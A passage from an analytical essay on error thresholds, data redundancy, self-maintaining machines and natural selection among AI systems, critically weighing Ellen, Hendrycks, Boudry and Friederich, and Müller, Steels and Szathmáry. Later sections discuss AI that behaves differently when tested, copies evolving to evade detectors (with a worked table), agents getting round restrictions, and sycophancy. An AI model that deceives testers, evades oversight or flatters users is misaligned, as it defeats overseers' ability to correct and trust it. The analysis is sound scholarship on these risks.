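If the correct version multiplies ten times as fast as its rivals (*s* = 10) and *u* = 10⁻⁴, the limit is 2.3/10⁻⁴, or about 23,000 letters. In a longer pattern, errors arise faster than selection removes them, and the correct version disappears despite this advantage.

The largest RNA viruses have about 30,000 letters, which is close to this limit, but how close depends on the numbers used. Gillings and colleagues give error rates for RNA as low as 10⁻⁶, which would allow 2.3 million letters. Coronaviruses, which have some of the longest RNA genomes, have an enzyme that corrects some of their copying errors. This suggests that longer genomes need more accurate copying, which supports Eigen's reasoning better than the match in length does.

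Accuracy affects the limit much more than competitive advantage does. Raising *s* from 10 to 100 only doubles the maximum length, while cutting errors to a tenth raises it tenfold. At DNA's lowest error rate, 10⁻¹⁰, the limit for *s* = 10 is 23 billion letters, nearly four times the 6.2 billion in a human cell. The largest known plant and animal genomes, at over 100 billion letters, can exceed this limit because most of their letters make little difference to survival, and only harmful errors count. The derivation also ignores sex, which can bring together undamaged stretches from two parents.

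### Why digital copying escapes the limit

Computers get round the error threshold by storing extra bits that reveal mistakes. The simplest method is to store each bit several times and take a majority vote. If each stored bit has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, a vote among three copies fails only when at least two are wrong, which happens about three times in 100 million. The table applies Eigen's formula to the remaining error rate, again with *s* = 10.

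| Times each bit is stored | Errors left after the vote, per bit | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 23,000 bits |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 77 million bits |
| 5 | 10⁻¹¹ | 230 billion bits |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 660 trillion bits |

Using seven times the storage increases the maximum length almost 30 billion times. Real systems do better by calculating a few check bits for a whole block of data. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that suitable codes can make errors as rare as engineers want. The flash standard that Hands summarises allows a consumer drive at most one uncorrected error in 10¹⁵ bits read. At that rate, reading a full one-terabyte drive would produce an error about once in 125 full reads, and further checks can catch most of those errors.

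Error correction also removes the need for selection. In Eigen's model, errors remain until the faulty versions are outcompeted, so a pattern with no advantage (*s* = 1) can't survive indefinitely at any length, because ln(*s*), and therefore the maximum length, is zero. But a computer can calculate a checksum, a short number, from each copy of a file, compare it with the original's checksum, and make another copy if they don't match, whatever the file contains.

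Gillings and colleagues suggest that digital copying is so fast that digital data may end up with about as many errors per year as living things. At the lowest error rates they give, however, digital data would need 10 million rounds of copying to accumulate as many errors as DNA does in one. The fastest bacteria divide about every ten minutes, so a file would have to go through nearly 17,000 rounds a second, each copy made from the last, to accumulate errors as fast as they do.

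Error correction doesn't depend on silicon. DNA synthesis often introduces errors, and engineers correct them with added bits, much as they do in silicon storage. The low error rate comes from the code and the machinery that applies it. Even a good code fails once too many bits in a block are wrong, so something has to check the data before that happens.

### What replacing lost copies adds

Solidigm's *SSD Data retention*, a note about Intel's drives, gives a simple example of repair. A memory chip that can hold data for one year will hold it indefinitely if something rewrites it at least once a year, which a powered drive does by itself. This rewriting preserves the pattern even though the charge in each cell keeps fading.

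Rewriting doesn't help when the whole drive fails, so a pattern also needs copies elsewhere. Suppose there are five copies, each with an independent 5% chance of being lost each year. A single copy lasts 20 years on average. If nobody replaces lost copies, the first of the five is lost after about 4 years on average. The second takes another 5, the third 6.7, the fourth 10 and the last 20, so all five are gone after about 45 years, little more than twice as long as a single copy lasts.

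If someone replaces the lost copies at the end of every year, the pattern disappears only when all five fail in the same year. The chance of that is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million.

| When someone replaces lost copies | Average time until all five are gone |
|---|---|
| Never | 45 years |
| Every 10 years | About 960 years |
| Every 5 years | About 8,400 years |
| Every year | About 3 million years |
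| Every year, with a yearly 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that destroys all five | About 10,000 years |

How long copied data lasts depends heavily on how quickly an archive replaces lost copies. Archives typically move their data to new media every seven to ten years, according to the National Academies. An archive that checked for lost copies only during these moves would be near the second row of the table, even with drives as good as those in the fourth.

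The last row shows the effect of a shared risk, such as a war or a software fault that reaches every copy. The yearly chance of total loss is 1 in 10,000 plus 1 in 3.2 million, and the second number adds almost nothing. More copies would barely help, since even a hundred exposed to the same event would last about 10,000 years on average.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) extends the calculation to a growing number of copies. He starts with one drive, adds another every year, and replaces any that fail. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data has a 29% chance of lasting for ever, because the yearly chance of losing everything halves with each new drive. Most of the danger comes at the beginning, so starting with five drives instead of one would raise the figure to 94%. But any fixed yearly chance of all the drives failing together, however small, reduces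 the chance of lasting for ever to zero.

Copies kept in different places can still share a risk. The National Academies reported in 2024 that Western Digital was the only supplier of read-and-write heads for the tape industry, and that a replacement supplier might take three to five years to set up. Even tapes kept on different continents would have depended on that company as their drives wore out.

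These calculations support the information frame, in which a pattern can outlast its media. With yearly replacement and no shared risk, the pattern lasts about 160,000 times as long as an average drive. But the calculations assume that someone will keep replacing drives for three million years, which a defender of the structure frame would question. Files need a separate copier, which can fail, whereas very old genes have needed no outside institution because each cell that copies them also helps to build the next cell that will.

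Suppose the institution looking after the five copies has a 1% chance each year of closing with nobody taking over. The institution would last 100 years on average, and the copies it left behind would last about another 45, so the pattern's expected life would fall from 3 million years to about 145. A sixth copy would add only about three years, whereas halving the risk of closure would add 100.

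## Whether machine intelligence could maintain its own hardware

An AI model's weights are useless without working processors and the equipment that powers and cools them, and all of this hardware eventually fails. Forecasts that AI will succeed humanity often take its maintenance for granted.

Before AI could exist without people, the robots Brazma imagines would have to take over maintaining its hardware. On OUPblog, he adds that the whole system would have to adapt as its environment changed, and he asks whether our civilisation could then outlast the solar system, with or without DNA. He finds this hard to imagine because life sets a high standard. DNA stores a bit in fewer than 50 atoms, and a cell's molecular machines work in parallel and back one another up. But he doesn't rule it out, because people have already made things that biology never did, such as chips that process information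 much faster than cells.

Machines could maintain their own hardware without matching a cell atom for atom, as long as they replaced their parts at least as fast as the parts failed.

### A factory that builds itself

Closure is the degree to which a system can make all its own parts, energy supply and instructions. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team examined it in detail by designing a factory for the Moon that could build copies of itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) divides closure into three requirements:

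- Matter: the factory can obtain every material it needs, and make and assemble every part.
- Energy: it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so.
- Information: it can direct all the work.

In the design described by Freitas and Zachary (1981), a 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon, and robots melt the soil into paving slabs for its foundation. Other robots dig up soil, a chemical plant separates it into useful materials, and further machines turn these into parts and assemble them. Solar cells over the site supply the power. Within a working year of being set up, the seed would make another 100 tons of its own components. These figures are very rough, and the estimated power requirement ranges from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts.

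Every machine that makes parts is made of parts, so the list of necessary machines might never end. The NASA team showed that it does end if making each set of parts requires machines with fewer new kinds of part. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and making every ten kinds requires machines with five further kinds. The total is 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on, which comes to 2,000. If every ten kinds required nine more, the total would be 10,000, and if they required ten more, it would be infinite. The world economy makes all its own machines, so some finite list must be enough. But the world economy also includes people, and the team didn't know how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

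The last few per cent of closure is the hardest to achieve. The team calculated that a factory would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of its own mass to obtain over 90% of its materials by mass. Obtaining all of them would take 45 kilograms for a design that used only 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements found in American industry. The team therefore thought it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10% from Earth. They called such imports "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples.

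Imports would leave the factory dependent on its supplier. If every seed built one copy a year, one seed would become 512 in nine years. At 96% closure, each of the 511 new seeds would need 4 tons from Earth, or 2,044 tons in all. The supplier could halt the growth by refusing to send these imports.

Closure by mass is also a misleading measure for AI, because chips weigh very little. Machines that made their own steel, cables and solar panels might supply 99.9% of their own mass, yet be unable to run an AI system once their last chips failed. The NASA team concluded that complete closure was possible in principle, and the lunar design included an electronics plant. But the team expected partial closure to be more practical in the near term, and the parts it was most willing to import included those that AI needs most.

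### Chips and robots today

Chip-making is still far from a closed system. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine has over 100,000 parts from a large network of specialised suppliers, who themselves use computers full of chips. A factory in Taiwan or Arizona can make these chips only while this network keeps delivering equipment, chemicals and replacement parts.

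Machines that had to survive alone, however, might need only chips good enough to run their factories, not the best ones. A slower chip with larger features is much easier to make, just as the lunar factory was much easier to supply when its designers used 18 elements instead of 84. Today's supply chain shows how far the current industry is from closure, but machines could probably manage with a simpler one.

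Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant where robots would build robots, supervised by about 100 people. In 2025 and 2026, manufacturers have been testing humanoid robots in car plants and warehouses, mostly for repetitive jobs such as moving parts and boxes. Repair is harder to automate because breakdowns differ and the robot has to reach, remove and replace parts that may be bent or corroded. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) concludes that most of the technical progress needed for a self-sustaining lunar industry is in robotics and 3D printing.

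Software has advanced further in finding and working around faults than in physically repairing them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handles breakdowns while training large models. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, Meta's software identified the faulty server 97.8% of the time. In normal use, software can also remove a faulty server and bring in a spare, but only if someone has already built and installed one. Engineers still have to investigate some faults themselves. Numerical errors interrupted one job 37 times, and engineers traced them to seven servers after investigations that each took from several hours to several days.

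### How long a cluster would last without spare parts

Published failure counts give a rough idea of how quickly AI hardware would run down if nobody replaced it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training an earlier family of models, records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the job used 16,384 GPUs, the processors that do most of the work in large AI models. Faults in the GPUs caused 30.1% of the interruptions, and faults in their memory caused another 17.2%. We can turn these numbers into a yearly failure rate:

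1. GPU and memory faults together caused 47.3% of the 419 interruptions, or about 198.
2. At 198 every 54 days, there would be about 1,340 in a year.
3. Dividing 1,340 by 16,384 gives a yearly rate of 8.2%.

If each fault destroyed a GPU, 91.8% of the GPUs would survive each year. Half would be left after about eight years and a tenth after 27.

Other reports give very different failure rates. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs, and GPU or GPU-memory faults caused 32% of them. With eight GPUs to a server, those faults amount to 3.3% of GPUs a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates between 2% and 5% a month, where many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. The table treats every failure as permanent.

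| Source of the failure rate | Lost each year | Half left after | A tenth left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues | 3.3% | 21 years | 69 years |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 8.2% | 8 years | 27 years |
| IBM, at 2% a month | 22% | 2.9 years | 9.5 years |
| IBM, at 5% a month | 46% | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |

These estimates overstate the loss from faults, because a fault that stops a job often leaves the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. If those shares applied to Llama 3's GPUs, the yearly loss would fall from 8.2% to 6.3% or 2.2% respectively. But the estimates understate the loss from ageing, because we can learn little from a 54-day count about what happens when fans, pumps and power supplies wear out. We also can't assume that newer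 chips will last longer, since *Leto* cites a finding that Nvidia's H100 has 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100.

Repair would make a large difference even without new parts. If 8.2% of GPUs fail each year and one dead GPU disables its whole server, an eight-GPU server has about a one in two chance (0.918⁸) of still working after a year. After 11 years, probably only one of the 2,048 servers would be intact, although about 6,400 GPUs would still work. A robot that could move these GPUs between servers could fill about 800 servers. Software can achieve part of this by working around broken machines. Meta's software, for example, drops the group of GPUs containing a fault and continues training with the others.

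Small clusters have fewer spare servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training job that used 60 servers and kept four in reserve, with hardware problems almost every week. If each problem had permanently disabled a server, the reserve would have lasted about a month.

Electricity would probably fail long before the chips did, because power stations need fuel and staff. If machines could keep the power on, the chips would fail gradually over years or decades. An AI system with capable robots could use that time to build the factories it lacked, but it would need to be able to make all of its own replacement parts before too much of its existing hardware failed.

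### Knowledge that dies with its device

If a digital computer running an AI model breaks, the same weights will run on any other computer that carries out the same instructions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, calls such systems immortal for this reason. Many copies of a model can also learn from different data and then share what they have learned by combining the changes to their weights.

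Copying learned weights from one machine to another requires chips that behave almost identically, and making them takes precise factories. The chips also need enough power to keep every 0 distinct from every 1. In 2022, Hinton proposed giving up this uniformity to save energy and simplify manufacturing. Each device would learn to use the quirks of its own circuits, as a brain learns to use its own neurons. But the weights learned on one device would be useless on another, and the knowledge would be lost when the device failed. Hinton calls this "mortal computation". A mortal machine could still teach another by showing it the right answers, but this transfers much less knowledge than copying the weights.

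A digital model can outlast any one computer, but only while something keeps making compatible ones. If mortal hardware, where what a model learns is tied to one physical device, really were easier to manufacture, machines might more easily achieve closure, the ability to make all their own parts. But they would lose the exact copying that makes digital AI look like a natural successor to DNA.

Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston develop Hinton's idea in *Mortal Computation* (2023). They draw on thermodynamics, cybernetics and the philosophy of life and death to argue that machines that imitate living things need this kind of mortality. In their framework, a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket separates a system from its surroundings while letting it sense and act on them. Inference, learning and selection work together over different timescales to keep the system in existence. The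 framework brings self-maintenance, which the usual account of software ignores, into the theory of computation, but it doesn't establish whether a machine could make its own parts.

### Ellen's argument that self-maintaining machines would displace us

If machines did achieve closure, people would lose the protection that comes from being needed. Remmelt Ellen, a writer on AI safety, argues that the result would eventually be human extinction, even if the machines had begun with goals that favoured people. He developed the argument with his mentor, Forrest Landry. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which takes its title from their name for the theory, limits it to machine systems that can sustain themselves without people. It therefore doesn't apply to current models. Ellen's reasoning runs as follows:

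1. Hardware wears out, so a system that survives without people must keep making new parts.
2. The parts and their software will vary, because manufacturing is never exact and a system that learns keeps producing new code.
3. Some variants will happen to make the hardware that holds them last longer or multiply faster, and these will become more common even if nothing intends it.
4. The system can't fully control this process. It can detect, predict and correct only a small share of its parts' effects on the world, whereas selection can act on all of them.
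5. Artificial hardware needs different conditions from people. Making chips involves melting silicon at about 1,400 °C, for example, and finished hardware tolerates a wider range of temperatures and pressures than the human body does.
6. Once machines do every kind of work better than people, they gain nothing by supporting people.

Ellen concludes that selection would favour whatever changes the surroundings to suit the hardware, until people could no longer live in them. He thinks this would take at most a few hundred years, and that the only safe course is never to build such a system.

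The first three steps are plausible, and they use the structure frame in an unusual way. Others have cited AI's dependence on hardware as a reason to doubt that it will replace us. For Ellen, the same dependence would make self-maintaining machines dangerous, because selection would favour anything that kept the hardware going. The difference between machines' needs and ours is less persuasive by itself. People live near steelworks, even though the furnaces would kill anyone inside them. Different needs threaten everyone only if machines keep expanding into the land, energy and materials that people use, which depends mainly on the fourth step.

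Some readers objected that selection needs variation, and that digital systems can copy themselves almost perfectly. The error-correcting codes used in storage support this objection. Ellen accepts that a computer can repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy. He replies that learning changes a system deliberately, and no stored copy can show how new code should behave in a situation that has never arisen. This is true of what a system learns, but the system could still keep its goals and safety checks fixed and verify them against stored copies. Ellen answers that unchanged code can have new effects in new surroundings. It can, but a goal that misfires in unfamiliar conditions won't necessarily favour more hardware unless selection acts on the errors.

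Others asked why a single, central AI should evolve, since it would have no rivals and could use many redundant copies of its controller to correct any part that drifted. Ellen replies that even a single system is a population of parts, which wear out and need replacing at different rates. He also asks what would correct the controller, and what would correct the corrector. The human body is also a population of cells, yet for decades it usually prevents them from competing. Ellen argues that evolution favoured bodies with good defences because they left more offspring, whereas a safeguard that protects people would only slow the machines down. But the machines that would gain an advantage are those that had dropped the safeguard, and a central controller's job would be to find and remove them.

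Whether machine intelligence could maintain its own hardware depends on how fast harmful variants spread and how fast its controller removes them. Suppose the number of copies of a harmful variant would grow by a fraction *s* each time the system replaces its parts, and the controller finds and removes a fraction *c* of them in the same period. The variant spreads only if (1 + *s*)(1 − *c*) is greater than 1. With an advantage of 1% and a removal rate of 2%, its numbers shrink by about 1% each time. With an advantage of 5% and the same removal rate, they grow by about 3%. Ellen therefore has to show both that some variants will have an advantage and that the controller will remove too few of them.

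Ellen's strongest reply is that selection would favour variants the controller couldn't detect, much as viruses evolve to escape the immune system. Meta's numerical errors are a mild example of faults escaping routine checks. But the engineers found the seven servers and built a test that runs identical training on different servers and compares the results. Detection can improve as variants become harder to detect, and Ellen gives no good reason to think it must always fall behind.

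A third objection was that intelligent beings can restrain themselves. One reader gave the example of India, where many Hindus have refused to eat cattle for thousands of years. An AI civilisation might have a similar rule against damaging the living world. Ellen replies that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, and that cattle need nearly the same conditions as people, so most of what people do to keep the Earth habitable for themselves also helps cattle. He adds that almost every group of machines would have to restrain itself, because one that didn't could keep growing. The point about shared biology is a fair answer to the example. But the restrained groups could act against the one that kept growing, as governments sometimes do. If enforcement were strong enough, restraint wouldn't have to be universal.

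Readers also doubted the timescale, and one suggested that the effect might still be too small to measure when the Sun dies. Ellen admits that he hasn't calculated how fast the selection would work. To support his estimate, he extends the past growth of human energy use and finds that waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. Energy use would have to grow by nearly 3% every year until then, and the calculation doesn't show how quickly machine parts evolve.

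Suppose the controller misses a variant entirely and the system replaces its hardware every five years. By the formula, a variant with a 1% advantage per replacement would take about 3,500 years to become a thousand times as common relative to the alternatives. With a 10% advantage, it would take about 360 years. Software could spread much faster because it doesn't have to wait for new hardware, but a controller can also compare software with a stored original more easily than it can any other part.

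## Whether AI systems are already subject to natural selection

Ellen's argument concerns machines that can survive without people, and none exist yet. Selection among AI systems may not require such machines, because developers already copy models, change them and drop those that do worse. The information frame predicts Darwinian competition among AI systems if they meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in success. But wheat and racehorses meet the same conditions without threatening anyone, so we also need to know who or what selects the AI systems.

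### The argument that selection will favour selfish AI

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce AI agents that act against human interests, even if nobody wants such agents. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. There will be many different AI agents, because people, companies and armies want them for different jobs.
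2. New agents will resemble earlier ones. This doesn't require exact copying, since even a model that developers train from scratch reuses earlier designs and data.
3. Some agents will spread more than others. Being useful helps an agent spread, but so does merely appearing useful.
4. Companies that hand decisions to AI will beat slower rivals, so people will gradually stop checking what the agents do.
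5. Agents under weaker rules have more options. One that must only avoid getting caught breaking the law will generally outperform one that must never break it.
6. Once AI agents design their successors, millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime, and the least constrained designs will change fastest.

By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant. Flukes don't plan this, but those that do it reach their next host more often.

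The first three steps are easy to accept but prove little. Hendrycks himself applies them to web browsers, which varied, inherited features from earlier versions and spread at different rates. Chrome largely replaced Internet Explorer because it offered things users liked, such as tabs and pop-up blocking. This selection did not harm users, so the conclusion depends mostly on the fourth and fifth steps.

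As with Ellen's hardware variants, looser rules help agents spread only if the advantage they give outweighs the losses when owners discover and withdraw those agents. Hendrycks gives good reasons to expect the advantage, but whether owners catch enough rule-breaking to cancel it depends on laws, customers and the quality of tests.

### Whether AI is domesticated

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They borrow Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, and find that AI differs from a typical biological population in most of them:

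- Source of variation: living things vary through mutation and the reshuffling of genes. Computers copy data so accurately that new variants of AI may come mainly from deliberate changes.
- Lines of descent: an animal inherits from one or two parents, while developers can borrow improvements from any other system, including a competitor's.
- Size of each step: biological lineages mostly change a little at a time, but engineers can replace a whole design.
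- Foresight: engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and they choose which results to keep.

Boudry and Friederich think that human control over selection matters most. Even if variants arise at random, a breeder decides which ones reproduce. They accuse Hendrycks of using a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

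Boudry and Friederich judge domestication by who controls reproduction. Biologists often consider house cats only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. AI is more clearly domesticated by this test, since OpenAI's GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other models. Domestication can also produce the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. But breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality, so Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe.

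An AI agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish traits until after its release. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would have to be selfish already, so this can't explain how selection made it selfish. Their reply is fair for an agent that plans to deceive, but selection can also make a system behave differently when tested without any plan. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, rewarded programs for solving mathematical problems. When he limited how much the programs could run, they were more likely to evolve a conditional stop. They halted early during the test, but when interacting with another program they bypassed the halt and copied themselves. These programs were much simpler than an AI agent and weren't hiding anything, but they show that a test can shape how a system behaves during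 the test without shaping what it does afterwards.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, makes a more detailed evolutionary case. It appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution".

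They distinguish two ways this could happen. Under breeder selection, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, as in the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe. Under ecosystem selection, nobody sets the criteria, and whatever copies itself best in an open environment becomes common. They regard ecosystem selection as much more dangerous because it reliably produces cheats and parasites, even among very simple systems.

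The evidence comes largely from experiments in digital evolution. Tom Ray designed one of the best known, Tierra, more than thirty years ago. Its programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and Ray gave them no other goal. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how parasites evolved that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and relied on neighbouring programs instead. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also evolved, but cheats invaded them. In Avida, where programs run faster if they can perform logical operations, contests between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex abilities.

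These experiments are good evidence about programs that already copy themselves with inherited differences, but copying alone isn't enough for evolution. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, searched 3 billion random sequences in Avida and found 170 that could copy themselves. Most of these could evolve, but some could not. Computer viruses and worms also copy themselves, yet *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) describes them as incapable of evolution. An AI model that escaped and made only exact copies of itself might do a lot of damage, but natural selection could not act on the copies because they would all be the same.

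Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to have much better sources of variation than random error. A language model could work out which function would help it survive or replicate, find suitable code in a public library and add it to itself. They compare this to bacteria, which can acquire a resistance gene from an unrelated species instead of waiting for the right mutation. AI systems could also pass on what they had learned, and developers can already combine useful changes by merging the weights of several models. This evolution could be far faster than evolution in animals, but it would not be blind when a system identifies what it needs and looks for it.

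The three also doubt that domestication will keep AI under control. Breeding cattle for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people or evade restrictions. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have surpassed every human player without becoming any harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves on a board. Agents that write code and use the internet have many more ways to get round a restriction, even if, as Boudry says, greater ability doesn't give them a reason to do so.

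Even good controls on reproduction could make the problem worse. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release for the PNAS paper, any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape it. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an agent exist, and ten have a change that hides them from a detector. If the detector removes 99.9% of the others each time it runs, then after two runs about one of the others is left, along with all ten hidden copies.

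| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| After one search | About 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| After two searches | About 1 | 10 | 91% |

The searches have removed nearly all the copies, but the detector can't identify almost any of those that remain. If they can still multiply, the next outbreak will consist mostly of copies it misses. A second detector that works differently would help, just as combining drugs helps against some infections. If one copy in a thousand could evade each detector, and evading one didn't make it easier to evade the other, only one in a million would evade both.

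Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see this as a reason to place AI reproduction under central human control, which the press release says must be "absolute and complete". They propose requiring human approval before an AI system can deploy or host itself, tracing where model changes come from, and testing routinely for deception. They also want licences, audits and staged releases. The proposal is easier to apply to future systems than to existing ones, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once a developer has published its weights.

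Their claims about the present are more modest. The Brighter Side of News reports that they consider current self-improvement experiments largely confined to controlled environments, that people still maintain the systems, and that no known agent can fully replicate itself. *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the website Open Forum, claims that modern AI already meets the conditions for evolution, because people can copy and vary models and are more likely to reuse those that perform well. These claims are compatible because the commentary uses "evolution" in a broad sense that includes breeding.

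### What people select today

An AI system has several parts that people can copy separately, and selection acts differently on each.

| What people select | Who decides on copying | How variation arises | What the next version inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone who has downloaded open weights | Further training, or merging models | All earlier weights if someone modifies a copy; mainly methods and data if training starts again |
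| Code that runs a model | Programmers, or software that applies their tests | Edits by people or by AI | The earlier program, apart from the edits |
| Prompts | Users and developers, or an automated search | Rewriting, often by a language model | Much of the earlier wording |
| Agents | Whoever runs them and pays for the computing | New memories, tools and instructions | Whatever someone saves and gives to the next agent |
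| Companies | Nobody copies a whole company, but customers and investors decide which ones grow | New products, staff and strategies | Existing staff and methods, plus ideas from rivals |

Weights are the closest thing AI has to a genome, but they don't evolve much like one. Storage systems correct copying errors, so nearly all variation comes from training or deliberate changes. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) says that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems", because many models are single units that can't generate variants by themselves. This is too strong as a description of the industry, since developers constantly produce variants, but the paper is right that a model does not vary unless someone or something changes it.

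Copying large models also requires computing power, which people control. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that even when AI systems start designing their successors, people will at first decide which systems receive computing power, and therefore which lineages grow. In that case, an AI system's success would still depend on whether people wanted more of it.

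Prompts, the written instructions that people give to models, come closer to textbook evolution. Systems such as Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt produce variations on a prompt, test them on a task and build on the better ones. Prompts are short and easy to copy and alter, so a search can run through many generations. Even when researchers have used this approach to find dangerous prompts that defeat a model's safety restrictions, a person chose the goal.

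Companies are better described as lasting structures than as copied information, because they replace their parts and grow without having offspring. They also decide what happens to a model's weights, so a model can disappear because its owner failed, regardless of the model's own qualities. Some competition that looks like natural selection among AI models is therefore competition among the institutions that keep them running.

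The best test of whether these processes are becoming less controlled is a system that changes itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents, each a program that uses a language model to write software. It repeats three steps:

1. It selects an agent from the archive.
2. A language model writes a modified version of that agent's code.
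3. It tests the new version on programming problems and keeps it if it works well enough to be worth building on.

The agents are programs that write code, so getting better at programming can also help them produce better successors. Zhang and colleagues reported that the share of problems the agents solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages.

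Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose both tests, so the agents had descendants only if they did what people wanted. But the experiment also shows that people can control selection without designing or inspecting each change. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of such work, finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. The studies do not yet show self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

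Outside the laboratory, it is harder to say who is selecting AI systems. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, platforms may favour whatever keeps people's attention, and criminals may select for attack skills. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that it resembles the history of dogs and crops, which thousands of people bred without a central plan. He adds that one selfish type of AI is less likely to take over if the people doing the selecting want different things.

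Boudry is right that selection by many breeders is still breeding, but it can produce traits that few of them intended. Darwin called an intermediate case "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed simply by keeping the animals they like best. Boudry describes current AI systems as sometimes annoyingly sycophantic. If people keep choosing the assistant that makes them feel good, they may reward flattery without asking for it. This differs from an AI system copying itself across the internet, but it is a form of selection that already affects AI. Even if a company controls the copying, users may not like the long-term result.

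### What changes when an agent directs the search

If AI systems increasingly produce and test their own variants, biological evolution may be a poor guide to how fast they evolve. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution in a simple mathematical model. In each generation, every individual chooses one of two actions, and only those that choose the one suited to the current environment have offspring.

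Suppose action A succeeds in 80% of generations and action B in the rest. A lineage whose members all choose A will die out the first time B succeeds. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its members choose A and 20% choose B. If A succeeds with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of members choose it, the average loss of growth per generation, in natural logarithms, is *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]. For *f* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, the loss is 0.19, so the lineage typically shrinks by about 18% relative to the best one in each generation.

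The three kinds of evolution reduce this loss in different ways:

- Darwinian: individuals can't change their inherited behaviour, so the population adapts only as better lineages replace worse ones. If one individual in a million starts with the best behaviour and the rest choose A half the time, its descendants will take about 72 generations to make up half the population. If it is one in a billion, they will take about 108.
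- Lamarckian: individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. If learning closed half the gap between 50% and 80% each generation, the loss of growth would be only about 0.03% after five generations, however rare the best behaviour was at the start.
- Agent-directed: individuals also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best for further learning. They decide how many variants to try.

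Lo and Zhao show that agent-directed evolution is fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest when learning is effective enough. Adding variants always speeds up adaptation, but the size of the gain depends on the problem. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly as 2 ln *n*, where *n* is the number of variants, so going from ten variants to a hundred doubles it. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. The best number of variants is therefore limited if trying them takes a lot of resources.

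A search also needs a measure of which variant is best, and that measure can be wrong. Suppose the evaluator in the example treats 60% as the ideal share for A, although the true figure is 80%. The agent will move quickly to 60% and score perfectly, but it will keep losing about 9% of its possible growth every generation. Trying more variants will only get it to 60% sooner. Natural selection could eventually correct the error, because it acts on actual results instead of the evaluator's score, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow.

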